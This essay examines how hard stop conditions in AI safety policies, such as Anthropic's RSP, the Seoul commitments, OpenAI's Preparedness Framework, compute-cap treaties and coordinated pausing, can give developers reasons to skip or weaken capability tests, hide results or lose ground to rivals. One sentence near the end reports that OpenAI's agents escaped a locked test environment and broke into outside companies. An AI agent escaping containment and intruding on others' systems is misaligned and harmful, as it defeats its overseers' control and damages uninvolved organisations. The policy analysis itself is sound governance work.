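# Perverse incentives created by hard stop conditions on AI training and deployment

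## What a hard stop is and how it differs from a conditional one

A stop condition is a rule that requires an AI developer to halt the training or release of a model once the work reaches a limit set in advance. Companies have written stop conditions into their safety policies, governments have persuaded companies to promise them, and some researchers want states to put them into a treaty. The rules concern the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time and the few developers who build them, and cover only the gravest harms. When Anthropic (2023), the American company behind the Claude models, wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it had in mind thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It based the scheme loosely on American biosafety rules, which require heavier precautions for more dangerous biological materials. Williams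 and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Critics argue that some stop conditions give developers an incentive to do what the rules exist to prevent.

A hard stop requires the developer to halt when a model reaches a specified line, regardless of the developer's safeguards or what its rivals are doing. A conditional regime allows work to continue past the line if stated conditions are met, such as having certain safeguards in place. Suppose tests show that a half-trained model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A hard stop would end the training there, while a conditional regime might let the developer continue if it had filters that block such requests and enough security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to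 run a copy. In both cases the test result is the trigger, meaning the finding or fact that activates the rule, and the level of dangerous ability is a capability threshold.

People often confuse hard stops with conditional ones, as Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) shows. Semafor, a news outlet, described it as a "binary trigger". On paper it was conditional, since Anthropic could train past a threshold once it had the protections for the next level. But the condition concerned only Anthropic's own safeguards. The company refused even to measure its models' danger against a baseline that included other companies' language models, because it feared a race to the bottom. It made one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A policy that is conditional on a company's own safeguards can therefore still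 be nearly a hard stop with respect to competition, which is the subject of most of the later dispute over the RSP.

Companies usually adopt conditional rules. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares companies' policies. These policies provide for a halt if the developer's safeguards are insufficient to manage the risk.

### Four questions to ask of any stop condition

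Stop conditions also differ in what triggers them, who measures the trigger, whom they bind and what lifts them. Besides the 2023 RSP, three examples cover most of the range.

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets thresholds of intolerable risk and promises, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is a conditional stop rather than a hard one, because the promise applies only if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the thresholds.

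OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* reserves Critical for capabilities that could open unprecedented pathways to severe harm.

The treaty version of a hard stop comes from researchers who want governments to be able to halt AI development together. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes what that would require. The main measure is a limit on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model.

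| | What triggers the stop | Who measures it | Whom it binds | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 RSP | A test result near the next safety level, while that level's protections are missing | Anthropic | Anthropic and, by contract, its distribution partners | The missing protections, or a finding that the test was too cautious |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Risk at or above a company's own threshold that no mitigation can bring down | Each company, with outside evaluators "as appropriate" | The signatories, voluntarily | Mitigations that bring the risk back below the threshold |
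| OpenAI's Critical level | A Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | OpenAI | OpenAI | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development |
| Treaty cap on training compute | A training run above the cap | Governments | Developers in the signatory states | Expiry of the treaty, or a decision by its signatories |

A capability trigger needs a test, and the developer has to run it while the capability is still growing. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test its models every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computation a model would have needed without any improvement in training technique). It aimed to include a buffer by setting the trigger about a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model that just missed the trigger at one test would have four times the effective compute at the next,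 which still left a factor of 1.5 before the dangerous level. For autonomous abilities, the trigger was passing half of a set of tasks that each take a human expert two to eight hours, and one success in ten tries counted as a pass. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was too immature to predict how large the buffer should be.

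A compute trigger needs no such test, because an inspector can count chips and running time without knowing what the model can do. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to setting compute thresholds, but they think capability thresholds still need significant work before they are usable. But compute limits become less effective as better algorithms produce the same capability with less compute, so one of their plans for a halt also bans some lines of research.

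In three of the four cases the developer does its own measuring, so the result depends a good deal on how thoroughly it tests. Elicitation is the specialist term for the effort to draw out a model's full ability, and poor elicitation makes a model seem less dangerous than it is. In 2023 Anthropic committed to testing with close to its best methods, and admitted that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on what a model can do. At OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Under a treaty, governments would do the measuring. According to Barnett and colleagues, governments could track chip shipments and inspect data centres with existing technology, but chips that securely report their own location do not exist even as working prototypes.

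A company policy binds only that company, and only while the company keeps it. If a company or country halts while others continue, the halt is called a unilateral stop. The Seoul commitments cover more companies but have no legal force, and the signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they explained themselves publicly. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher whom the UK government quoted at the time, welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. A treaty would bind every developer, but only in the countries that sign it.

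The RSP went into most detail on what lifts the stop. When a model triggered a test, Anthropic had to check whether the containment measures for the next level were ready. If they were, it could switch them on and continue training. Otherwise, it had to pause and study the result. If the test proved over-cautious, Anthropic could write a better one, amend the policy and resume. If the model really was close to the next level, training had to wait until the measures existed. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic had to lock down the weights at once and decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

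The 2023 beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or lower after mitigation, so a model at the Critical level could be developed further only if safeguards lowered its score. The 2025 revision calls for sufficient safeguards during development, but according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at that level.

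The Critical level came into use in 2026. Declaring a threshold means formally stating that a model has reached it, or that the developer cannot show that it hasn't. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in a model called Astra, and paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model Critical and announced stronger safeguards for its release. The project continued, as a conditional regime allows. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the rule may change.

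A treaty cap can run for a fixed term. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and colleagues that Barnett and colleagues review, would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) for two decades. It would also require licenses for AI work above certain compute thresholds, so treaties too can mix hard and conditional parts.

### When the required safeguard does not exist

A conditional rule lets a developer continue if a safeguard is in place. If nobody knows how to build the safeguard, the developer cannot meet the condition however much it spends. The rule then has the same effect as a hard stop, except that a research result could end the halt.

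The usual example is the protection of model weights. A thief who has the weights can run the model without its owner's filters and monitoring, so safety policies ask for tighter security as capability rises. RAND, an American research institute, devised a scale of security levels for this. Level 4 would protect weights against theft by state-level adversaries, and Level 5 is meant to stop the strongest states even when they make theft a priority. In 2023, Anthropic guessed that its own fourth safety level, ASL-4, would require making theft prohibitively costly for states, even if they had help from many employees and the model itself. It expected this to take new security research and years of planning.

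Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the RSP, makes the stronger claim that standards such as Level 5 are not currently possible. He had an interest in saying so, because he was defending a decision to loosen Anthropic's commitments, but the 2023 text suggested the same thing when the company faced no pause. If he is right, a developer that makes Level 5 its condition for continuing has promised to stop until someone works out how to meet it.

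Evidence of safety can be missing in the same way. When Anthropic announced the 2023 policy, it warned that ASL-4 might require assurance methods that were still unsolved research problems, such as examining a model's inner workings closely enough to show that it is unlikely to behave catastrophically. Some cases fall between a hard stop and a conditional one. If engineers know how to build a required safeguard but need three years to finish it, the requirement is in effect a three-year stop, and a company with rivals may see little difference between that and a ban.

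### How Anthropic made and dropped its pause commitment

In version 1.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government initiative, called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and pointed out that the company was acting unilaterally. Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, kept the commitment but widened the emergency exception into an escape clause that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent ones. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate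 safeguards. Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Its main reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also said the old rule gave it an incentive not to declare higher thresholds. Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1, on 2 April, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. People still disagree about how firm the original promise was. The 2023 announcement spoke of a system that "implicitly requires" a temporary pause, and Karnofsky writes of "implied" commitments, while others maintain that Anthropic promised more than it now suggests.

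### The objections

Critics raise three objections to hard stops. Developers who know that finding a certain capability will halt their work may avoid testing for it or declaring it. A developer or country that stops alone gives up its lead to those who continue. The halted work may also move to less careful developers or to jurisdictions with looser rules, an effect known as displacement. It is an open question whether conditional regimes remove these incentives or only hide them in the judgement that a developer's safeguards are good enough.

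## The case that hard stops backfire

Someone can oppose hard stops and still believe that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky, whose February 2026 essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* sets out the critics' case most fully, helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He regrets that governments show so little interest in rules strict enough to keep the risk low, but he objects to the incentives that hard stops create. Any one of the three objections could be true without the others.

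### The price of a finding

Suppose the company training the half-trained model described earlier, which might help someone make a biological weapon, is under a hard stop and runs the tests itself. It may keep training before the test and after a clean result, but it has to stop after a positive one. As far as the rule goes, testing can only leave the company worse off.

The company may have other reasons to test. Customers ask about safety, lawyers worry about lawsuits, and staff may not want to contribute to deaths. The company tests only if B is greater than p × C, where B is the money value of these reasons, p is the chance of a positive result, and C is the cost of the stop.

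In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, B is $300 million, p is 0.3 and C is $2 billion. The expected cost of testing is 0.3 × $2 billion, or $600 million, which is twice the benefit, so the company doesn't test. If a conditional rule instead lets the same company continue training the same model once it installs safeguards costing $200 million, the expected cost falls to $60 million. That is $240 million less than the benefit, so the company tests. But if nobody can build the safeguards, C goes back up to $2 billion.

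With these values, the company breaks even at p = B/C = 0.15. A company that sees a 5% chance of a positive result will test, because the expected cost is only $100 million, but one that sees a 30% chance won't. The rule therefore leads to testing by the companies least likely to get a positive result.

This calculation leaves out whether the company expects to obey the rule and whether its staff have motives other than money. C matters only as far as the company expects to obey, and a company that wrote its own rule can rewrite it, so its real C is never higher than what it would lose by breaking its word. If everyone inside expects to break the promise, it won't discourage testing, but it won't stop training either. Some people would also run the test however large C was, because they want to know whether they are about to do something terrible. The critics need only claim that the company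 has a financial incentive not to test, and that this incentive grows with C.

A company in this position can respond in three ways. The crudest is to skip or delay the test. Outsiders can often see this, at least when the company used to publish its results.

Testing with weak elicitation is harder to spot, because the company runs the test on schedule but doesn't try very hard to bring out what the model can do. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, notes that developers can have an incentive to understate a model's capabilities to meet regulatory standards. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) warns that companies might design evaluations that look rigorous but are fairly easy to pass, and that outside evaluators face the same temptation if companies prefer to work with lenient ones. This can happen without anyone cheating,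 as when staff stop at the first clean result or put a borderline score down to noise. Nobody can yet put a true upper limit on what a model can do, so nobody can prove that they should have tried harder. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical model of such tests, leaves perverse incentives for low-quality auditing as an open question, but suggests that one warning sign is money going to tests that are unlikely to make estimates of danger more accurate or more timely.

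The company can also test thoroughly and not declare the result. It then learns what the model can do without triggering the stop, and faces consequences for its silence only if someone finds out. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), developers who have no duty to document dangers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of them, and lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) describes a similar gap in reporting to governments, giving the example of a person who prompts a model into revealing nuclear secrets and could face criminal penalties for receiving them. A milder alternative to silence is to argue that the threshold hasn't been met. Most thresholds are described in words, so a company can reason in good faith that a worrying result falls just short, and Karnofsky says he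 felt pressure of this kind at Anthropic.

Not disclosing a model's dangerous capabilities is probably less bad for safety than never testing for them. A company that knows what its model can do may tighten its security or block dangerous requests without announcing why, but it has no reason to take these steps if it hasn't tested.

### What economists have found about testing and disclosure

Economists have studied a closely related problem since the 1980s. In it, a seller can find out whether its product is bad, and the law may or may not require it to tell customers what it finds.

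Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reached a result they called paradoxical: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose." If sellers may keep quiet and tests are free, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result, so every seller except the worst does better by publishing. If the law makes sellers reveal whatever they know, a law-abiding seller who says nothing must know nothing, and buyers treat the product as average. Refusing to test is therefore a workable strategy under a disclosure law, although such a law does not always end testing.

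*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) is less helpful to the critics. It concludes that people have too much incentive to acquire information when disclosure is voluntary, and that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers. Only buyers may need to be allowed to keep silent, because otherwise they might not acquire information that is useful to society. An AI developer is a seller, so on a straightforward reading Shavell's model favours making developers disclose.

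That conclusion assumes that the seller and the buyer know equally much before anyone investigates. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) state this assumption in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* but drop it in their own model. Suppose a woman has lived in her house for ten years and suspects that there is water under the foundations. She could hire a surveyor, but she would then have to show the report to any buyer. Bar-Gill and Porat find that when the information is useful mainly for fixing the problem, sellers who expect bad news don't investigate, so that buyers can't tell their houses from better ones that nobody has surveyed. A survey would do the most good in the houses of these sellers. An AI developer is in much the same position, since it has watched its model train and has seen what the previous one could do. In the illustration, likewise, the company that fears a 30% chance declines to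 test. Even so, mandatory disclosure does better than voluntary disclosure in Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, because a seller who is free to hide bad news learns things that no buyer can act on. Voluntary disclosure can do better only in more complicated versions of the model.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies the case nearest to AI, in which a firm can pay to learn how much harm its product does. If the firm must disclose what it learns, the information is worth the average profit it makes when it and its customers know the harm and it sets its price to suit, minus the profit it makes when everyone assumes average harm. This value is always positive. It is higher still if disclosure is voluntary, because a firm with bad news can hide among the firms that never tested, so more firms test. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either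 rule can be better for society, because voluntary disclosure produces more knowledge but customers receive less of what is known.

The critics' point is stronger for hard stops than for any of these cases, because a bad test result ends the project. In the economists' models, bad news lowers what customers will pay, but the firm goes on selling. Polinsky and Shavell's firms skip a test only when the test itself costs too much, whereas a developer facing a hard stop might refuse even a free one. Good news is also worth less to the developer. A safe product can fetch a higher price, but few customers are likely to pay extra for a chatbot because it performs poorly at designing pathogens. The literature therefore supports the direction of the critics' argument, but its models contain no penalty as large as a forced halt and cannot be used to estimate how strong the effect would be.

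Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules have the same effect under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm however careful it was, because customers know they will be compensated and stop caring about the risk. It is hard to see how this could work for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

### What a duty to test would change

Polinsky and Shavell also note that the problem would disappear if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms find out. An obvious remedy for AI is therefore to make the test compulsory. If inspectors have a chance q of catching a company that skipped the test, and the fine is F, skipping has an expected cost of q × F. The company then tests if B + q × F is greater than p × C. In the illustration, q × F has to exceed $300 million, so the fine must be over $600 million if inspectors catch half of the offenders, and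 over $3 billion if they catch one in ten. These fines are large, but q could be close to 1, since inspectors can ask to see the report.

The weak point is how thoroughly the company tests. Let d be the chance that the test detects a dangerous capability the model really has. The chance of having to stop is then d × p. Suppose the private benefit of testing is also proportional to d, since the company learns less from a sloppy test. The test is then worth d × (B − pC) to the company.

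Under the hard stop, the amount in brackets is minus $300 million. A perfect test costs the company $300 million on balance, and one that catches a tenth of dangerous models costs it only $30 million. If the company has a duty to test, it will look for the least thorough test that satisfies the inspector, and a modest fine is enough to make it run that one. Under the conditional rule, the amount in brackets is plus $240 million, so the company wants the best test it can get, until the testing itself becomes too expensive.

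The law could also try to specify how thorough the testing must be, as some American product rules do. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples. Bicycle makers have to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers have to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic. These rules are narrow, but they cover things that an official can write down, such as a weight, a flame and a time. Good elicitation is much harder to specify, because the best techniques change as models do, and the developer's own staff usually know most about them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares AI firms with financial firms, which tend to game their stress tests, and concludes that regulators would still have to work out when to inspect and what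 to look for.

A stricter law could treat any untested model as if it had crossed the line. Skipping the test would then cost the full $2 billion for certain, so every company would test. But each company would still choose its own d and would have the same reasons as before to keep it low.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes another way to encourage honesty, which is to reduce or cancel the penalty for a company that finds a violation through systematic audits, reports it promptly and corrects it. These rules, called safe harbours, help when the penalty is a fine. But the whole purpose of a hard stop is the halt, and a government that lets a company carry on because it reported and fixed the problem has made the stop conditional.

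### Moving the work elsewhere

According to the displacement argument, a halt shifts AI development elsewhere because it does not reduce demand. When one developer stops, its customers still want a better model, its investors still have money, and others can hire its engineers and use its chips. The halted company might also move a training run to a country without the rule, or shift to work the rule doesn't cover. A ban on large training runs, for example, would still let developers improve algorithms and buy more chips, so the first run after the ban could be a much bigger jump than it would have been without one.

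A hard stop can push work to other developers, and whether that makes the world more dangerous depends on how much work moves and who takes it over. Suppose a share m of the halted work moves, and each unit is r times as risky when the new developers do it. If the halted work carried one unit of risk, the moved work carries m × r, so the rule backfires if m × r is greater than 1. If the work becomes three times as risky, the rule does net harm once more than a third of it has moved. If the new developers are equally careful, displacement can at worst cancel the benefit, unless the total amount of work grows. The critics' case therefore requires both that a lot of the work moves and that the people who take it over are much less careful. This is only a sketch, because it adds up the risk from everyone's work, and the danger may come mainly from whoever first builds a certain kind of model.

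Voluntary stops tend to halt the developers who would have been most careful, because the companies that worry most are likely to bind themselves most tightly. If a cautious company halts, the researchers who share its caution may also leave frontier work, while the others can find jobs at its competitors.

In its 2023 introduction to responsible scaling policies, which Karnofsky quotes, METR warned that cautious developers might slow down "while incautious AI developers move forward as fast as they can." METR therefore included an escape clause. A company that found its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, and had run out of other ways to prevent it, could keep scaling if it told its staff, its board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe.

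Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a possible trade-off between advancing a country's own AI and adopting safety measures that might slow it down, particularly if the country thinks others are not adopting them. The expectation that work will move elsewhere can therefore prevent a rule before any work has moved. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear that a slowdown by the United States alone would give up the frontier to China. Chinese developers are closing the gap with open-weight models. Because anyone can download the weights of these models, work that moves to China may end up in a form that nobody can switch off.

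### Giving up the lead

A unilateral stop can backfire even if no work moves elsewhere. Rivals could continue with the same staff and budgets, and after some months one of them would have the most capable model in the world.

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause commitment was that if responsible developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research, which assumes that such research needs access to the newest models. The version of its policy in force since July 2026 still concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is therefore a forecast, and no company has yet tested it by stopping alone for a long time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that the company felt it "wouldn't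 actually help anyone" for it to stop training models, Futurism reports.

Karnofsky gives further reasons for keeping the lead. He compares the race to a game in which the player who is ahead can most credibly offer a draw. A leader that proposes that everyone slow down is offering to give something up, whereas rivals can dismiss the same proposal from a company that has fallen behind as an attempt to hold them back. He also expects a pause to spur on the other developers and probably to help them raise money and recruit.

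People often call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would rather everyone stopped than everyone raced, but does best by racing while the others stop. Axios used the term to describe a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories asked Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development because, they said, "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one lab from slowing down alone. If they are right, an enforceable agreement would solve the problem, because all the players already want it.

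Karnofsky rejected the comparison in February 2026. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, which suggests they are not waiting for a chance to stop together. A lone stop achieves little on either view, but if he is right, some participants would have to be forced into an agreement. He allowed that this could change, and it may have by July, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had discussed the need to slow down with the White House.

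Whether a developer loses its lead by stopping depends on how big the lead is and how long the stop lasts. A developer that is a year ahead could halt for six months and still be in front when it resumed, but one that is a month ahead could not. Karnofsky grants that a few developers might slow AI development somewhat if they were far ahead of everyone else. The argument that hard stops backfire is strongest against long stops by developers with close rivals, and much weaker against short stops by a clear leader.

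### The grey zone

A natural reply is that stopping alone is worthwhile because of what it leads others to do. A company that gives up billions of dollars to stop shows that it means what it says, and a government that ignored its warnings might respond to the sacrifice.

Karnofsky's answer is the "grey zone", his term for the gap between being unable to make a good case that the risk is low and being able to make a broadly compelling case that it is high. His example is ASL-3, the safety level at which Anthropic adds protections against people who want its models' help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic switched these protections on in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a good deal of work, including a well-funded randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was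 high.

A policy like the old RSP calls for action when a developer can no longer show that its model is safe. Karnofsky expects governments and the public to act only when someone can show that a model is dangerous. A company that stopped before then would take on all the disadvantages of stopping without being able to prove the danger. Meanwhile, its rivals would be releasing similar models, probably without any visible disaster. In today's political climate, he thinks, the company would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and most people would see the stop as a false alarm. That could also make them slower to believe the next warning.

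The grey zone also makes it hard to decide where to draw the line. If a company stops early enough to avoid imposing serious risk, it will not yet have evidence that would persuade anyone else to stop. By the time it has that evidence, it will have been taking the risk for some time. Karnofsky thinks he and others were wrong in 2023 to imagine that a single line could both prevent the risk and persuade others. He has the same doubt about METR's escape clause. A company that invoked it inside the grey zone would be announcing an emergency it could not demonstrate, and he fears that other developers would learn only that they can drop such commitments when keeping them becomes inconvenient.

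The width of the zone probably varies with the danger. Karnofsky's evidence comes from one threshold at one company, and it concerns weapons, where no one can run the decisive experiment. Hacking is different because a model can demonstrate it. Axios reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Axios counts this among the events that turned industry opinion towards a slowdown. A stop that followed such an incident would not look like a false alarm. Karnofsky says that a lone pause could be the right choice in some future circumstances, but he has very little confidence that anyone can describe those circumstances precisely enough in advance to commit to pausing.

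### Which rules are open to which objection

A developer can avoid a finding that would trigger a stop only if it measures the trigger itself and can avoid learning the result. A government laboratory that ran its own tests, with its own elicitation, would remove the first condition. A limit on training compute would remove the second, because a developer knows how much compute it has used even if it lies about the amount. Covering more developers does not solve the problem by itself, since a treaty that bound every developer on Earth but let each run its own tests would still give them all a reason to test badly.

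Displacement and the loss of the lead both depend on the rule binding only some companies, and they happen no matter who does the measuring. The crying-wolf problem also depends on partial coverage, because a company doesn't need to persuade its rivals to stop if the rule already binds them.

| | The rule covers some developers | The rule covers all developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers measure the trigger** | Avoided findings, displacement and a lost lead (example: the 2023 RSP) | Avoided findings (example: a world treaty with self-run capability tests) |
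| **Outsiders measure the trigger** | Displacement and a lost lead (example: a compute cap in some countries) | None of the three, though developers may still hide forbidden work (example: a world compute cap with inspections) |

The problems also make each other worse, because much of what a company loses by stopping is business that goes to its rivals. In the illustration, suppose that $1.5 billion of the $2 billion is business lost to rivals and the other $500 million is the cost of delay. If a positive result halted every developer whose models had reached that level, C would fall to $500 million and the expected cost of testing to $150 million. That is less than the $300 million benefit, so the company would test, even under a hard stop. Developers just below that level might then have a new reason to want a positive result, since it would halt the leaders while they caught up.

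## The case for hard stops

Most people who want hard stops today want governments to impose them. One proposal is the treaty cap that Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellect and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

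Neither proposal is much like the 2023 RSP, under which one company tested its own models and promised to halt alone. The defenders' main reply to the critics is that a hard stop can avoid both of these weaknesses.

### Counting computation

A cap on training compute requires a developer to stop at a set number of operations, whatever the model can do by then. Regulators count in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A company can calculate its total before training starts. For example, 10,000 chips running for 100 days, each doing 400 trillion operations a second, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

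A cap of this kind answers most of the critics' first objection, about testing. No test result triggers a stop, so a company will test if it gets any benefit from testing, unless it expects bad results to lead the government to lower the cap.

According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cost and compute may be the only workable measures until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. But it makes this case most confidently for light duties such as registration. A company wrongly covered by a registration rule has to do some extra paperwork, while one wrongly covered by a hard stop loses a model. For rules that limit what developers may do, the paper accepts that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate but not decisive reason to wait.

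Compute caps also go out of date. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. Three years after a government sets a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a training run just under the cap would produce a model that would have needed about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the law passed. To keep blocking models with the same abilities, the government would have to lower the cap to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and each reduction would put more organisations and data centres under inspection.

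A fixed number can also become too broad. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, includes the complaint that draft legislation from Anthropic defines frontier models as those trained on 10²⁵ FLOP, when today's frontier models use about 10²⁷. HotAir gives no source for the 10²⁷ figure. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Anthropic's public proposal of June 2026 also used 10²⁵, but Quartz (2026) reports that it covered only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, which would spare small firms. These thresholds determine which models the rules cover. None of them would halt a training run, but a cap that did would become outdated in the same way. A regulator could keep revising the cap, but developers would then lobby the regulator, and the rule would lose some of the firmness its defenders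 wanted.

One alternative is to measure the model instead of the training run. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want to track perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next stretch of text. Perplexity would reflect a better algorithm even if compute stayed the same. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A good score also doesn't show whether the model can design a pathogen.

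Checking compliance is also a burden. Counting chips is less intrusive than testing models, because the inspector doesn't need to see the weights or the code. But governments would still have to track, permanently and in every country that has them, where large numbers of chips are and what their owners are doing with them. The ban on some lines of research that Barnett and colleagues discuss would go further, since officials would also have to monitor what people work on. All of this assumes that developers can't hide or move a large training run, and whether they can is an empirical question.

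### Pausing together

Compulsory testing by outsiders is the other way to keep developers from controlling the measurement. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how a group of developers could halt work based on such tests. Under this scheme, when a frontier model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and publishes no related research. Other developers are told of the failure and do the same. They resume only after the first developer has studied the model and taken adequate precautions, which may include passing harder tests than the ones it failed. The halt begins as a hard stop, since existing safeguards do not exempt a developer from it, but it can end once these conditions are met.

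A shared pause weakens the incentive to avoid testing in two ways. First, a developer that fails a test loses less to its rivals, which cut the expected cost of testing to $150 million in the critics' illustration. Second, refusing to test gives a developer less protection, because someone else's result can halt it anyway. If there is a 40% chance of that, and the results are independent, the developer's own test adds only 60% of $150 million, or $90 million, to its expected costs. This second effect disappears if every developer expects the others not to test honestly.

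Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

| | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
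| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing changes the incentive least. Developers promise nothing, but the public expects them to publish their results before a release so that other researchers can raise concerns. The pressure therefore falls on companies that publish. A company can avoid it by not publishing or, as Alaga and Schuett acknowledge, by running tests in a way that keeps its model below the threshold, intentionally or not. Withholding results would hurt a company only if people took it as bad news, as the buyers do in Matthews and Postlewaite's model. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions to this one.

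Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract to have a third party test their models, so no developer decides alone whether to test or how thoroughly. But courts often can't force a company to keep such a promise, so a developer that fails a test may prefer to break the contract, pay the penalty and continue training. If pausing would cost it $500 million and the penalty is $200 million, it saves $300 million. Alaga and Schuett suggest large penalties, closely tied to revenue, to make this prohibitively expensive. The signatories also have a reason to choose a lenient tester, because one developer's failure halts them all. The contract may also be illegal, since European and American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit development. Alaga and Schuett think separate agreements with an industry body might avoid this problem, but they don't claim to be experts.

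With a mutual auditor, a company can no longer look for an easier test. It can't withhold a bad result either, because the auditor already has it and has permission to tell the other developers. But the company can still refuse to join. A pause might cost it billions of dollars, and Alaga and Schuett expect developers to take that risk only if they trust the auditor and their main competitors join too. They consider this version close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could fill this role, ARC Evals, which has since become METR.

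Under a legal requirement, frontier developers can't opt out. Each has to hire an outside auditor and report failures to a regulator, which can fine those that don't. This gives a company that wants to avoid a halt more reason to try to influence the law. Alaga and Schuett expect some developers to lobby for weaker requirements, and worry that governments may want regulators to go easy on the industry. They still think states should eventually adopt a legal requirement.

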